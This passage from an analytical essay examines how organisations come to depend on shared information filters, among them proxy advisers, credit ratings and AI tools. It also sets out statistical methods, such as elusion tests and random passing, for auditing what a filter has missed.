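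A military could measure the degree of control in exercises. It could give similar officers different selections from the same intelligence, and then give different officers the same selection. If changing the selection altered 30 decisions in 100 and changing the officer altered five, approval by an officer would be a weak safeguard. Such figures would strengthen Davidovic's argument, because without them it can't establish which systems have too much control.

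### Staff, spare attention and training

An obvious objection to Davidovic is that human staff have always filtered information for those who decide. The police officer in her own example is a person, and March and Simon described in 1958 how people in organisations pass conclusions upwards without the evidence behind them. If selection by somebody else defeats judgement, then ministers and generals who rely on staff have long been unable to exercise it.

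The reply is right that final approval was never enough by itself, but replacing staff with an agent can still matter. A general can question an analyst about what she left out, and over the years he learns what she tends to overlook. An agent can also answer questions, but its stated reasons may not reflect how it made the selection. Ten analysts will also miss different things, unlike ten copies of one agent. Human staff have blind spots too, so the comparison depends on the staff as well as the agent.

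A filter can also free people's attention for harder questions, but it doesn't always do so. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with 44% less reading. But in Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid did no better at keeping their symbol on the target, and found the work just as difficult. A manager who saves two hours a day on email improves her judgement only if she uses some of that time for something like visiting suppliers. Her organisation gets no such benefit if it responds by doubling her workload.

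Training and interface design can help, although most of the evidence again concerns wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that, among 20 trainee radiologists, the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower at the higher level of training, but this is a very small sample. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models if they are also trained to use AI.

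*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two findings about design. People rely less blindly on an AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they can increase it.

Both findings need adapting to cover items the filter leaves out. A manager can't decide about bids she hasn't seen, but before opening a shortlist she can write down what she expects a good one to include, such as a firm with no more than three late deliveries a year. An explanation of why the filter kept each item won't help her much, because she would still have to read the discarded bids to check what it dropped. A short label on the list, such as "the five cheapest of 60 bids", would be more useful. She could see from it that the filter had ignored punctuality, and ask for another list.

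## How organisations become dependent on outside filters

A label such as "the five cheapest of 60 bids" helps the purchasing manager only if somebody can give her a different list. If her firm has bought the shortlisting from an outside company that applies one rule for all its clients, and the colleague who used to read the bids has left, she knows what the list leaves out but can't do much about it, because her firm has become dependent on the filter.

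An organisation is *dependent* on an outside filter when it can no longer do the filtering itself, check it or replace it without unacceptable expense or effort. Heavy use alone doesn't amount to dependence. An office may run every incoming message through a spam filter without depending on that product, because a rival would work about as well and take an afternoon to install. A pension fund that consults an outside adviser for only a few weeks each spring may depend on that adviser completely. An organisation can also depend on a filter that its staff think is poor, if they have nothing to put in its place.

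Four questions help to tell dependence from mere use.

1. Can the organisation still do the work? It can find out by having staff sort one day's items by hand, then counting the hours they took and the important items they missed.
2. Can it check the work? For this it needs the discarded items, some knowledge of the selection rule, and somebody who can recognise a bad result.
3. Can it switch to another supplier? The cost includes moving records, retraining staff and running both filters side by side for a while.
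4. Would it notice a failure? A filter that gradually gets worse still produces a tidy list every morning.

Few offices could sort all their spam by hand, but this rarely matters as long as they can switch to another filter. Few could generate their own electricity either, but everyone notices a power cut within seconds. A filter that starts dropping tenants' messages is harder to notice, because the repairs manager just sees fewer of them. Failing the fourth test, noticing when the filter fails, is therefore especially dangerous, because the organisation doesn't find out that it needs to do the work itself, check the filter or replace it.

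The third test also determines how much power the supplier has. If replacing a filter costs $60,000 and the firm plans three years ahead, the supplier can charge up to $20,000 a year more than an equally good rival before the firm would save money by switching. It could instead let the service get worse by an amount worth the same to the firm.

Organisations usually become dependent on outside filters without deciding to, through steps that each save money at the time. The staff who did the sorting move to other jobs, new staff learn only how to use the supplier's software, and managers write procedures around the supplier's scores.

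### Votes at thousands of meetings

Proxy advisers are one of the best-documented cases. Investment firms hold shares in thousands of companies for their clients, and each company's shareholders vote at its annual meeting on directors, executive pay and sometimes mergers. Most investment firms vote by proxy, without attending. A proxy adviser reads the companies' documents, recommends how to vote on each item, and often casts the votes as well. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, control more than 90% of the market, according to the US Justice Department.

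Few investors could do all this reading themselves. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025), a theoretical paper, reports that Vanguard, one of the largest fund companies, voted on 184,521 items at 13,490 companies in 2022. That volume alone explains much of the demand for proxy advice. At five minutes an item, the reading would take more than 15,000 hours a year, or about eight people working full time. Vanguard can afford to employ them, but a small fund that holds the same shares has just as much to read and far less income from fees. The number of items ISS covers worldwide has also grown, from just over 240,000 in 2005 to nearly 590,000 in 2024, according to FCLTGlobal.

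Even investors who could afford the research have little reason to do it. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026) point out in *Other People's Votes* that an investor who studies a proposal pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other shareholder. If a fund owns 0.1% of a company and spends $2,000 on research, a better decision has to add $2 million to the company's value before the fund breaks even. That assumes the fund's vote decides the result, which it rarely does. An adviser can do the research once and sell it to many investors.

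### "We will vote all proxies"

The law increased this demand. Brian Daly described how in a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026). He heads the division that oversees investment firms at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a US financial regulator. He said many practitioners trace current practice to a 1988 letter in which the Department of Labor treated voting as part of a pension manager's duty to clients. The SEC adopted a similar principle in a 2003 rule. The next year, its staff indicated in two letters, since withdrawn, that investment firms could avoid their own conflicts of interest by outsourcing votes to a proxy adviser.

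When the SEC issued the 2003 rule, it wrote that a firm would not necessarily breach its duty by leaving some proxies unvoted, for example if voting cost more than it was worth to the client. Over the following decades, however, almost all firms adopted policies that included the line "we will vote all proxies". A firm that has promised to vote on tens of thousands of items needs either a large staff or an outside filter.

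Daly, speaking for himself and not for the SEC, conceded that the agency's past actions "may have contributed" to firms seeing proxy advice as "a de facto regulatory safe harbor", a practice that in effect protects them from penalties. His history of the industry is not neutral, since he strongly criticised the advisers' political influence in the same speech. But his admission is more credible because it counts against his own agency.

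A firm that buys advice for legal protection gets the protection whether or not the advice is good. It therefore has less reason to check the advice or compare suppliers than a firm that buys advice to vote better. Many firms also use the adviser's recommendation as their default vote. Daly noted that they can override it, but that overriding any default takes effort.

### How many investors follow automatically

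Critics call it "robo-voting" when an investor follows an adviser's voting recommendations exactly, without reviewing them. Shu (2020), in *Proxy Advice Industry and Its Growing Influence*, estimated that the share of ISS's customers who followed its recommendations blindly rose from 12% in 2006 to 23% in 2017. Fund companies that offer index funds, which track a list of shares, were more likely than others to vote this way. The practice may not have kept growing, since the Manhattan Institute's *Proxy Advisors and Market Power* found a modest move away from it in 2020.

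The other 77% were not necessarily independent. In *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick used data from a major adviser and found that about 80% of funds received recommendations that were based on a customised policy and differed substantially from the adviser's standard ones. Hu and colleagues argue in their 2026 article that most investors therefore use automatic voting to carry out choices they made in advance, and save their attention for close contests and large holdings.

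Unlike robo-voting, customising a policy gives an investor control over the selection rule. But the investor may still rely on the adviser to collect the facts and apply the rule to each company. If the adviser misreads a table of executive pay, its standard and custom recommendations can both be wrong. An investor who would never look at that company separately fails the fourth test under either arrangement.

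Small firms are probably the most dependent. Georgetown University's *Proxy Advisors* (2026) describes the concern as greatest for investment firms that can't afford much research of their own and may delegate their votes almost entirely.

Hu and colleagues propose that advisers attach "attention flags" to recommendations that involve difficult trade-offs, high stakes or facts specific to one company. Many clients already receive similar alerts on request, but those who ask are mostly the ones who already pay attention, so Hu and colleagues would make the flags the default for everyone. This would help with hard cases that the adviser has recognised, but an adviser who has misunderstood an item would have no reason to flag it.

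### Shared advice and investors' own research

An unbiased adviser that is better informed than any of its clients can still make their joint decisions worse. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2016; revised version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2019) shows this with a model.

In the model, shareholders with one vote each decide by majority on a proposal that is equally likely to raise or lower the value of every share by 1. Each shareholder can pay a cost c for her own research, which gives the right answer with probability p. She can instead pay a fee f for the adviser's recommendation, which is right with probability π, or do neither and vote at random.

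Malenko and Malenko give an example with 35 shareholders, who would each be right 65% of the time if they did their own research, and an adviser who is right 75% of the time. If all 35 did their own research, their mistakes would mostly cancel out, and the majority would be right about 97% of the time. If all 35 followed the adviser, the majority would be right 75% of the time, because everybody would be wrong whenever the adviser was.

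A shareholder may still prefer the adviser. Her vote changes the result only when the other 34 split evenly, and in the simplest case she learns nothing from such a split about whether the adviser is right. If the recommendation and her own research cost the same, she compares the adviser's 75% with her own 65% and buys the recommendation. Her research would have added an independent opinion to the vote, but she ignores that benefit because most of it would have gone to the other shareholders.

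Research is expensive, so even without an adviser, not every shareholder does it. With c at 0.015, each shareholder does research with a probability of 44.5%, and the majority is right about 79% of the time. Once the adviser enters, it maximises its profit by setting a fee just low enough that nobody finds research worthwhile. By the model's formulas, about 21% of shareholders then buy the recommendation, the rest vote at random, and the majority is right only about 70% of the time. In this example, the adviser improves decisions only if it is right more than 92% of the time.

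Even a perfect adviser can do harm, because it earns most by charging a high fee to a few customers. With 35 shareholders, about six buy its advice. If research costs half as much as in the first example, many shareholders would do their own if there were no adviser, and their decisions are worse with a perfect adviser than with none.

Regulation can backfire for the same reason. A rule that lowers the adviser's fee improves decisions if no shareholders were doing their own research, because more of them then vote with some information. But if some were still doing research, a lower fee may lead more of them to stop. Requiring advisers to disclose their accuracy can also either help or harm.

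This model may not apply well to some investors, because they might not have done the research that the adviser supposedly displaces. Malenko and Malenko acknowledge that if investors would have done none, any informative adviser is an improvement. A small index fund probably would have done none. Uninformed investors also don't vote at random in practice. Hu and colleagues expect that with weaker advice they would mostly defer to the company's management. The model therefore describes large investors better, because they have analysts who could study a merger but might not bother if a recommendation is already available.

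### Three ways out

In 2026, American investors and regulators tried to reduce this dependence. JPMorgan built its own filter, the government pressured the suppliers, and the SEC told investment firms that they could vote less.

JPMorgan's asset management arm announced in January that it would stop using proxy advisers for American companies. It replaced them with Proxy IQ, an in-house AI tool that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings (Saini, *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*, 2026) and gives recommendations to the firm's portfolio managers (Mayer Brown, *New Proxy Advisor Developments*, 2026). JPMorgan had prepared for the change over several years. Banking Dive reports that it had already planned to remove outside recommendations from its voting systems by the end of 2024.

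In August, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it did not intend to take antitrust action against the proxy adviser ISS, which was then newly founded. The department had assumed that ISS would advise only on voting. ISS now also sells consulting to companies, so some of its income comes from the companies whose proposals it judges. The department added that the market's concentration raises competition concerns, but that following an adviser's recommendation does not. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) stresses that the withdrawal is neither an enforcement action nor a finding that ISS broke the law.

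More competition would make switching easier, but it might not make clients any better at checking. Meanwhile, Glass Lewis, the second-largest adviser, with more than 1,300 clients, has been adding services. In September it completed a merger with Clarity AI, which sells sustainability data and AI analysis. According to *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* (Dina, 2026), the merged firm plans to link investment analysis, sustainability data and voting in one platform, where clients now often use separate systems. A single platform may save clients work, but those who want to leave will have to replace several services at once. Both firms reported that more than 90% of clients renew, which could be because clients are satisfied or because they can't leave.

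The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, issued on 2 December, confirms that an investment firm need not accept the authority to vote a client's shares. With full disclosure and the client's informed consent, the firm and client can agree that the firm will never vote, will only abstain, or will vote only on certain matters such as mergers. A firm that does vote must still investigate enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The next day, SEC chairman Paul Atkins called on firms to rely less on any single source of advice, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026).

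A firm that stops voting no longer needs the filter, but other shareholders still decide the vote. One option in the guidance is mirror voting, in which a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. Suppose funds that mirror own 30% of a company and investors who follow ISS own 14%. The ISS followers hold a fifth of the remaining 70%, so the mirroring funds cast a fifth of their votes the same way, and ISS's recommendation determines 20% of all votes instead of 14%. If the mirroring funds used to follow ISS themselves, its share falls from 44% to 20%. The guidance can therefore strengthen or weaken the adviser's influence, depending on which funds adopt mirror voting.

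Another option is to pass the choice on to the fund's investors. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, reports that 507,000 investors in Vanguard's funds had chosen a voting policy by July 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier. Weighted by assets, 38% of the selections were to vote with the company's board, and 28% were to follow Vanguard's own policy. Most of these investors' money therefore follows another standing recommendation, and few of them could be expected to read thousands of company documents.

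Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026) describes proxy advisers' influence as subsiding and the season's votes as highly favourable to companies. This fits Hu and colleagues' prediction that weaker advice would lead to deference to management. But the SEC also changed how it handles shareholder proposals, and investors voted on far fewer of them than the year before, so the results can't show that weaker advice caused the favourable votes.

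### An in-house tool and its model

JPMorgan called itself the first major investment firm to "fully eliminate" its reliance on outside proxy advisers for American votes. If the tool replacing them, Proxy IQ, runs on a language model rented from an AI company, the firm still depends on an outside supplier.

JPMorgan would still be better off on some of the four tests. It chooses the data and writes the instructions, so it can look up why the tool recommended a vote. This is difficult with an outside adviser, because advisers disclose little about how they reach their recommendations (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Transform Proxy Advisory Practices*, 2025). JPMorgan could also switch models fairly easily, since several companies sell general-purpose models of similar ability. But it would have to test each replacement, and each new version of the same model, because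 an update can change a model's preferences, as happened with Gemini in the shopping experiment.

Giving up ISS and Glass Lewis does little to change a firm's ability to do the work by hand. JPMorgan's portfolio managers know the companies they invest in, but they would struggle to read the documents for 3,000 meetings. Failures may even become harder to notice. A firm that received recommendations from both advisers could look into the cases where they disagreed with each other or with its own view. Without them, it loses that comparison unless it builds a substitute.

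Companies also have more trouble correcting a factual error when 50 investment firms each run a private tool, because they may not know which firms have the fact wrong. With two large advisers, they have only two firms to contact.

For smaller firms, an AI tool may be just another outside filter. In the part of his speech reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026), Daly recommended AI and imagined an agent that assesses hundreds of companies' documents against an investor's own values, practically for free. He added that people would need to review its output. Hu and colleagues doubt that firms will keep doing this review under competition, because such a system costs little to run but a lot to supervise, and firms that skip supervision can charge less. They want a legal minimum of human judgement for votes that require it. Without one,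 a small fund that relies on an adviser's staff to read the documents could switch to an AI agent without anyone reading its output.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings show the harm that can result when many organisations depend on the same few filters. A rating agency reads the details of a bond and reduces them to a grade, with triple-A the safest. From 1975, American regulators used these grades to set how much capital securities firms had to hold, and many funds' rules allowed only bonds above a certain grade. As with proxy advice, the law gave investors a reason to obtain the grade whether or not they believed it. Three agencies issued most ratings and charged the companies that sold the bonds.

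During the housing boom, the agencies gave top grades to many mortgage-backed bonds. The official US inquiry into the crisis reported in 2011 that Moody's, one of the three, rated about 30 mortgage-related securities triple-A every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year. Investors around the world had relied on the same wrong grades, so many tried to sell at once. In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules.

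The comparison is imperfect, because a bad vote rarely costs investors as much as a bad bond and doesn't force anybody to sell. But investors could see that the ratings had been wrong when borrowers stopped paying. An investor who follows bad advice on a merger usually doesn't learn what the other choice would have brought, so a proxy adviser could perform poorly for longer before clients noticed.

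### When everybody misses the same item

The risks of depending on a filter fall mostly on the organisation that uses it, but when many organisations use the same filter, they also make the same mistakes. Suppose an important item reaches five organisations, each with a filter that catches 95% of important items. If the filters' misses are independent, all five organisations miss the item with a probability of 0.05⁵, or once in 3.2 million cases. If all five use the same filter in the same way, they all miss it once in 20 cases.

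| Result | Five independent filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| All five receive the item | 77% | 95% |
| Some receive it and others miss it | 23% | 0% |
| All five miss it | 0.00003% | 5% |
| Total misses per 100 items | 25 | 25 |

The total number of misses is the same in both columns, so whether sharing is worse depends on what a miss leads to. If one organisation that spots a dangerous product can warn the rest, independent filters protect all five almost perfectly. Karl Deutsch relied on the same idea when he replied to Simon that overlapping information should reach people by more than one route. But if all five must act for the response to work, as when each controls one section of a pipeline, the shared filter is better, because at least one organisation misses the item in only 5% of cases instead of 23%.

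Real filters fall between these extremes, and a small overlap in what they miss removes most of the protection. Suppose each filter misses 5% of important items, but one in five of those misses is an item that every filter misses, perhaps because it is a scanned page that none of them can read. All five then miss about one important item in 100, compared with one in 20 for the shared filter and one in 3.2 million for fully independent filters.

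### Algorithmic monoculture

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can leave employers worse off as a group, even when it is more accurate than their own reviewers. Each employer may still gain by adopting it.

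In a small example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good, and chance decides which firm picks first. Each firm's own reviewers rank the good applicant first 65% of the time, and a program that both firms can buy does so 75% of the time. When either makes a mistake, the good applicant is equally likely to come second or third. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good applicant.

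| | Other firm uses its own reviewers | Other firm uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewers | 45.4% | 41.7% |
| Firm uses the program | 51.7% | 43.8% |

Each firm does better with the program, whether or not the other uses it. But when both use it, each has a 43.8% chance of hiring the good applicant, compared with 45.4% when neither does, because both firms then use the same ranking. If the program ranks a poor applicant first, the first firm to choose hires that person, and the second has no independent assessment to help it find the good one.

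This can happen without any dramatic failure, and the loss here is small. Applicants may have more at stake than employers. If one firm's reviewers underrate an applicant, that person can try another firm, but if every firm uses the same program, the next application is likely to get the same low score.

Language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so buying from several suppliers offers limited protection. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose their wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with a similar design, agreed more. Larger and more accurate models also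 had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

That finding complicates the idea that competition among AI suppliers will protect organisations. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that different models still make may be more alike, possibly because developers train on much of the same text. Fifty investment firms that each use their own in-house tool could therefore be less independent than they look. Still, the study mostly measured answers to test questions, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. Filters built on the same model can also differ in their data, instructions and cut-offs.

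### The case for one good filter

Defenders of a shared filter can reply that independence is of little use if all five systems are mediocre. A supplier with many clients can pool their data, hire specialists and correct an error for everybody at once. If this raises recall from 95% to 98%, and the five organisations each receive the same 100 relevant items, their total misses fall from 25 to 10, although all five now miss the same two items.

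Suppose each organisation's miss does one unit of harm, and K is the extra harm when all five miss the same item. Independent filters do an average of 0.25 units of harm per important item, since joint misses are so rare that K barely matters. The shared filter does 0.10 + 0.02K, which is less if K is below 7.5. For five housing associations in different towns, K is probably close to zero, because one missed repair doesn't make another worse. For five banks that would all have to sell the same bonds, it could be far above 7.5.

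Organisations that share a filter can also share the work of testing it. If a proper test of a security filter takes 200,000 labelled alerts, five organisations with separate filters need to label a million in total, whereas five that share a filter could label 40,000 each. Each would also have to check that the pooled alerts resemble its own, since a filter that works well on average can still work badly for a client with unusual systems.

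But clients who share the cost of testing a filter can also leave the testing to one another, since they all benefit from a careful audit no matter who pays for it. Unless a contract or a regulator assigns the job, a filter with a thousand clients may be checked less than one with a single concerned owner.

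## How to find out what a filter has missed

An organisation that audits its filter will easily find the false alarms, because they appear on the reader's screen, while the misses stay hidden. In the week of 10,000 items, the reader sees all 495 needless items and none of the five important ones that the filter dropped, so she can only complain about needless reading. If the supplier responds by switching to the strict threshold, she will probably think the filter has improved, because needless reads fall by 80%, even though misses more than triple.

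Some misses surface later, as when the tenant who smelled gas gives up on email and phones instead, but others never do. A firm that loses $150,000 when its supplier fails may never connect the loss with a message that its filter dropped in March.

### Learning only from what got through

The *selective labels problem* arises when an organisation learns how a case turned out only if an earlier decision let it through. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives three examples. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if it releases him, and an employer sees only the work of people it hired. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on the problem in medical testing, child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation.

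Retraining on such data can make a mistake permanent. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 10%. It has lent to ten self-employed people, two of whom defaulted, so its model estimates their risk at 20%. If the true risk is 6%, ten loans will produce two or more defaults about 12% of the time, so this is just bad luck. But the bank now refuses every self-employed applicant, collects no more data on them, and keeps its estimate of 20% however often it retrains the model. If the bank had underestimated the risk, it would have kept lending, and later defaults would have corrected the estimate.

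An email filter can get worse when it is retrained if its developer labels every dropped message unimportant. Suppose 1,000 messages of some kind arrive and 50 of them matter. The filter passes 20, and the reader finds one that matters. If the developer labels the 980 dropped messages unimportant, only 0.1% of the messages will be marked important in the next model's training data, when the true figure is 5%. If the new filter drops any message with less than an estimated 1% chance of mattering, it will probably drop all messages of this kind.

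Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by giving extra weight to the passed cases that most resemble the dropped ones. This doesn't help with kinds of cases that the filter never passed. It can also mislead if the people who made the earlier decisions knew something that isn't in the records. If a loan officer lent only to the self-employed applicants who impressed her in person, their repayments are a poor guide to how the applicants she refused would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines this problem.

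De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest that where experts consistently make the same decision about a kind of case, a developer can use that decision as the missing label. This is reasonable if the experts are right when they agree, but if they share a blind spot, their mistakes become labels in the training data. The only sure way to learn about the items a filter has dropped is to check some of them.

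### What each kind of exclusion leaves behind

How an auditor can look depends on how the item disappeared.

| What happened | What remains | How to look for the item |
|---|---|---|
| The filter deleted it | At most a log entry | Keep copies for a while and sample them |
| The filter ranked it too low | The whole item, with its score | Read below the point where readers stop |
| The summary left out its main point | The original and the summary | Compare some summaries with their originals |
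| The agent never found it | The agent's search queries | Search again by a different route |

Low-ranked items are the easiest to audit, because they are still available. Whether deleted items can be audited depends on how long the system stores them, which somebody probably decided for reasons unrelated to auditing. If the system erases blocked messages after a week, nobody can check a month later what it blocked. An audit that samples only dropped items will not find what the summaries left out.

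Items that an agent never found are the hardest to check for, because an auditor has no list of them to sample from. If the agent searches a fixed collection, such as a firm's own files, the auditor can sample passages that it did not retrieve for a given question. On the open web, the auditor has to run other searches, perhaps in another language or under the parent company's name, and can never be sure that they cover everything.

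### The elusion test

American lawyers have worked on this problem for years, because each side in a lawsuit must hand over the relevant documents it holds, and the other side can't see what it kept back. They use software to search collections that can run to millions of documents, then check the search by reading a random sample of the documents the software rejected. The rejected documents are called the null set, and the share of them that are relevant is called the *elusion*, so this check is called an elusion test.

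In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* (2018), a dispute over the price of a drug, the plaintiffs asked for such a sample and the drug company objected to the expense. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found the sampling reasonable and proportionate. It also observed that parties often prefer not to know what they missed, because the answer may be bad and lead to more costs.

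The plaintiffs wanted a sample with "a confidence level of 95% and a margin of error of 2%", which requires about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a resulting "odd fixation" among lawyers on the number 2,399. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that stating how many documents somebody read would be plainer. The margin can mislead when important items are rare. In the weekly example, 2% of the 9,410 discarded items is 188 items, nearly twice the 100 important ones in the whole week.

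A better calculation starts from the possible number of misses. Suppose the discard pile has N items, m of them important, and an auditor reads n at random. The chance that she finds none of the m is about

(1 − n/N)^m.

If she finds nothing, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, any m for which this chance is below 5%. With N at 9,410 and n at 300, the chance drops below 5% only when m reaches 93. A clean sample of 300 therefore still allows about 93 misses. The reader found 95 important items on her own list, so the filter's recall could be as low as about 50%.

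To see how many reads a stricter result takes, set the chance to 5% and solve for n:

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m)).

Limiting the misses to five means ruling out six, so n is 9,410 × (1 − 0.05^(1/6)), or about 3,700.

| Discarded items read, none important | Hours, at a minute each | Misses ruled out | Lowest possible recall | Chance of finding nothing if the filter missed five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
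| 300 | 5 | 93 or more | 51% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 17 | 27 or more | 79% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 33 | 13 or more | 89% | 30% |
| 3,700 | 62 | 6 or more | 95% | 8% |

In the example, the filter missed five items, so an auditor who reads 3,700 will normally find about two of them. She can then rule out 14 or more misses, but not 13, so recall could be as low as 88%. Her reading takes 62 hours, while the filter's own list takes less than ten hours to read. To rule out even a single miss, she would have to read about 8,940 items, or 95% of the pile.

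Checking a filter takes more reading when important items are rare. If 3,000 of the 10,000 items were important, a filter with 95% recall would miss 150 of them, and finding no important items in a sample of about 134 discarded ones would be enough to rule out lower recall. If only 100 were important, the same assurance would take 3,700 reads, because the auditor would be looking for five items among thousands.

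No method avoids this much reading without extra assumptions. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that the number of items an auditor must read grows in proportion to the size of the discard pile divided by the number of misses she wants to rule out. This holds even if she chooses each item based on what she has already read. The paper also proves that labels on the passed items, however many there are, put no limit on the number of misses, because the passed items would look the same whether all of the discarded items were important or none were.

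They warn of a related trap in how suppliers might report results. If 1% of all items are relevant, a filter with recall of only 50% can still meet an impressive-sounding guarantee that the relevant items it misses make up no more than 0.5% of all items.

An organisation with a steady flow of items can spread the checking over time. An auditor who reads 300 discarded items a week for 13 weeks reads 3,900 in total and typically finds two important ones. If she finds two, she can be 95% confident that the filter misses, on average, no more than about 15 important items a week, which puts recall at 86% or better. This assumes that neither the filter nor the mix of incoming items changed during the quarter. If she uses what she found to improve the filter, she needs a fresh sample to test the new version.

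### What document reviews have measured

An elusion test covers only the items that the software discarded, not those that people discarded. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that testing only the software's discards can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected.

Gilbert's (2018) order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* sets out a way to estimate what a document review has missed. When software has helped with the review, the party samples 500 documents that the review marked relevant, 500 that human reviewers rejected and 2,000 that the software excluded from human review. A lawyer who knows the case reads all 3,000 without being told which group each came from. Suppose the groups contain 10,000, 20,000 and 70,000 documents, and she judges 450, 25 and 20 of the sampled ones relevant. Scaled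 up, these results suggest that the review found 9,000 relevant documents, while human reviewers wrongly rejected 1,000 and the software wrongly excluded 700. Recall, the share of relevant documents that the review found, is therefore 9,000 out of 10,700, or 84%. An elusion test that sampled only the documents the software excluded would have suggested 93%, because it would have overlooked the 1,000 that human reviewers rejected.

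Under the order, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove that the review was adequate. The parties also have to consider what the missed documents contain, since missing 100 copies of a memo they already have matters less than missing one new letter.

Any estimate of what a filter has missed depends on who decides what is relevant. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared two products on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation and reported 88% recall for a generative AI tool and 64% for an older machine-learning tool. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found the comparison unfair because human reviewers made the final decision on the older tool's selections but not on the AI's. Treating both tools the same way removes the AI's advantage.

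| Who has the last word | Recall of the generative AI tool | Recall of the older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The tool | 88% | 97.2% |

The older tool reached 97.2% by returning most of the collection, so using its result would take a lot of reviewing. Cormack and Grossman also developed a competing method, which does well in their analysis. The figures are imprecise because they rest on 73 relevant documents that one expert found in a sample of 1,000. The true value behind the 88% estimate could be anywhere from 78% to 94%.

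The human reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers considered relevant. A filter trained on either set of judgments would score badly against the other. One person's judgments also vary. Cormack and Grossman cite a study in which an archivist judged documents twice, and the documents he marked both times made up between 60% and 81% of those he marked at least once.

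When important items are rare, disagreement of this kind can produce more false finds than real ones in an elusion test. If an auditor reads 3,700 items and wrongly marks one in 200 of the unimportant ones as important, she will have about 18 false finds along with the two real ones. A colleague can check those 20 in a few minutes, but nobody will check the important items she missed.

Tests on known answers have shown that filters can miss a lot. In *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), 46 of 54 sets of screening decisions by language models missed more than half of the papers that belonged in a systematic review. Some of the models were small and all are now old, so current ones should do better. But a research team that checked only the papers those models accepted would have seen no sign of the problem.

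### Cheaper ways to look

Other methods take less work than a large elusion test, but each reveals only some of the missed items. The figures in the table are for the week of 10,000 items.

| Method | What it can reveal | Cost and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass 1% of discarded items at random | Misses of every kind, and what came of them | 94 extra reads a week, to catch one miss about every 20 weeks |
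| Plant test items | Recall for the kinds of item the tester thought of | A few hours of preparation; no information on other kinds |
| Sample more heavily near the threshold | Whether the cut-off is too strict | About 500 reads; overlooks items that the filter scored very low |
| Run a second filter | Items that only one of the filters catches | Another system and about 470 reads; overlooks shared blind spots |
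| Log the reason for each discard | Whole categories that one rule removes | Little reading; a model's stated reason may not be the real one |
| List the discarded items briefly | Unexpected senders, subjects or languages | Five hours for all the subject lines, at two seconds each |
| Let senders appeal | Items whose senders notice and care | Staff time; nothing from senders who never learn of the discard |

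With *random passing*, unlike an elusion test, the organisation acts on the items as usual, so it finds out how they turn out. If the bank lends to 50 self-employed applicants chosen at random, it can expect about three defaults. If three do default, the total including the first ten loans is five in 60, or 8.3%, which is below the bank's limit, so it can start lending to the group again. In some fields the harm from such mistakes would be unacceptable. No court, for example, would release dangerous defendants at random to improve its data. With email, the extra messages should look like any others on the list, or the reader will skim them.

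*Planted items* avoid the problem of rarity, because the tester decides how many there are. If she plants 100 messages that she knows are important and the filter passes 95, its recall for messages like those is probably between 89% and 98%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest a related test, in which the tester alters real relevant items by adding spelling mistakes or scanning errors, or by changing the wording. The results of either test apply only to the kinds of item included, so they don't cover cases the tester hasn't thought of, such as a gas leak described as "a funny smell".

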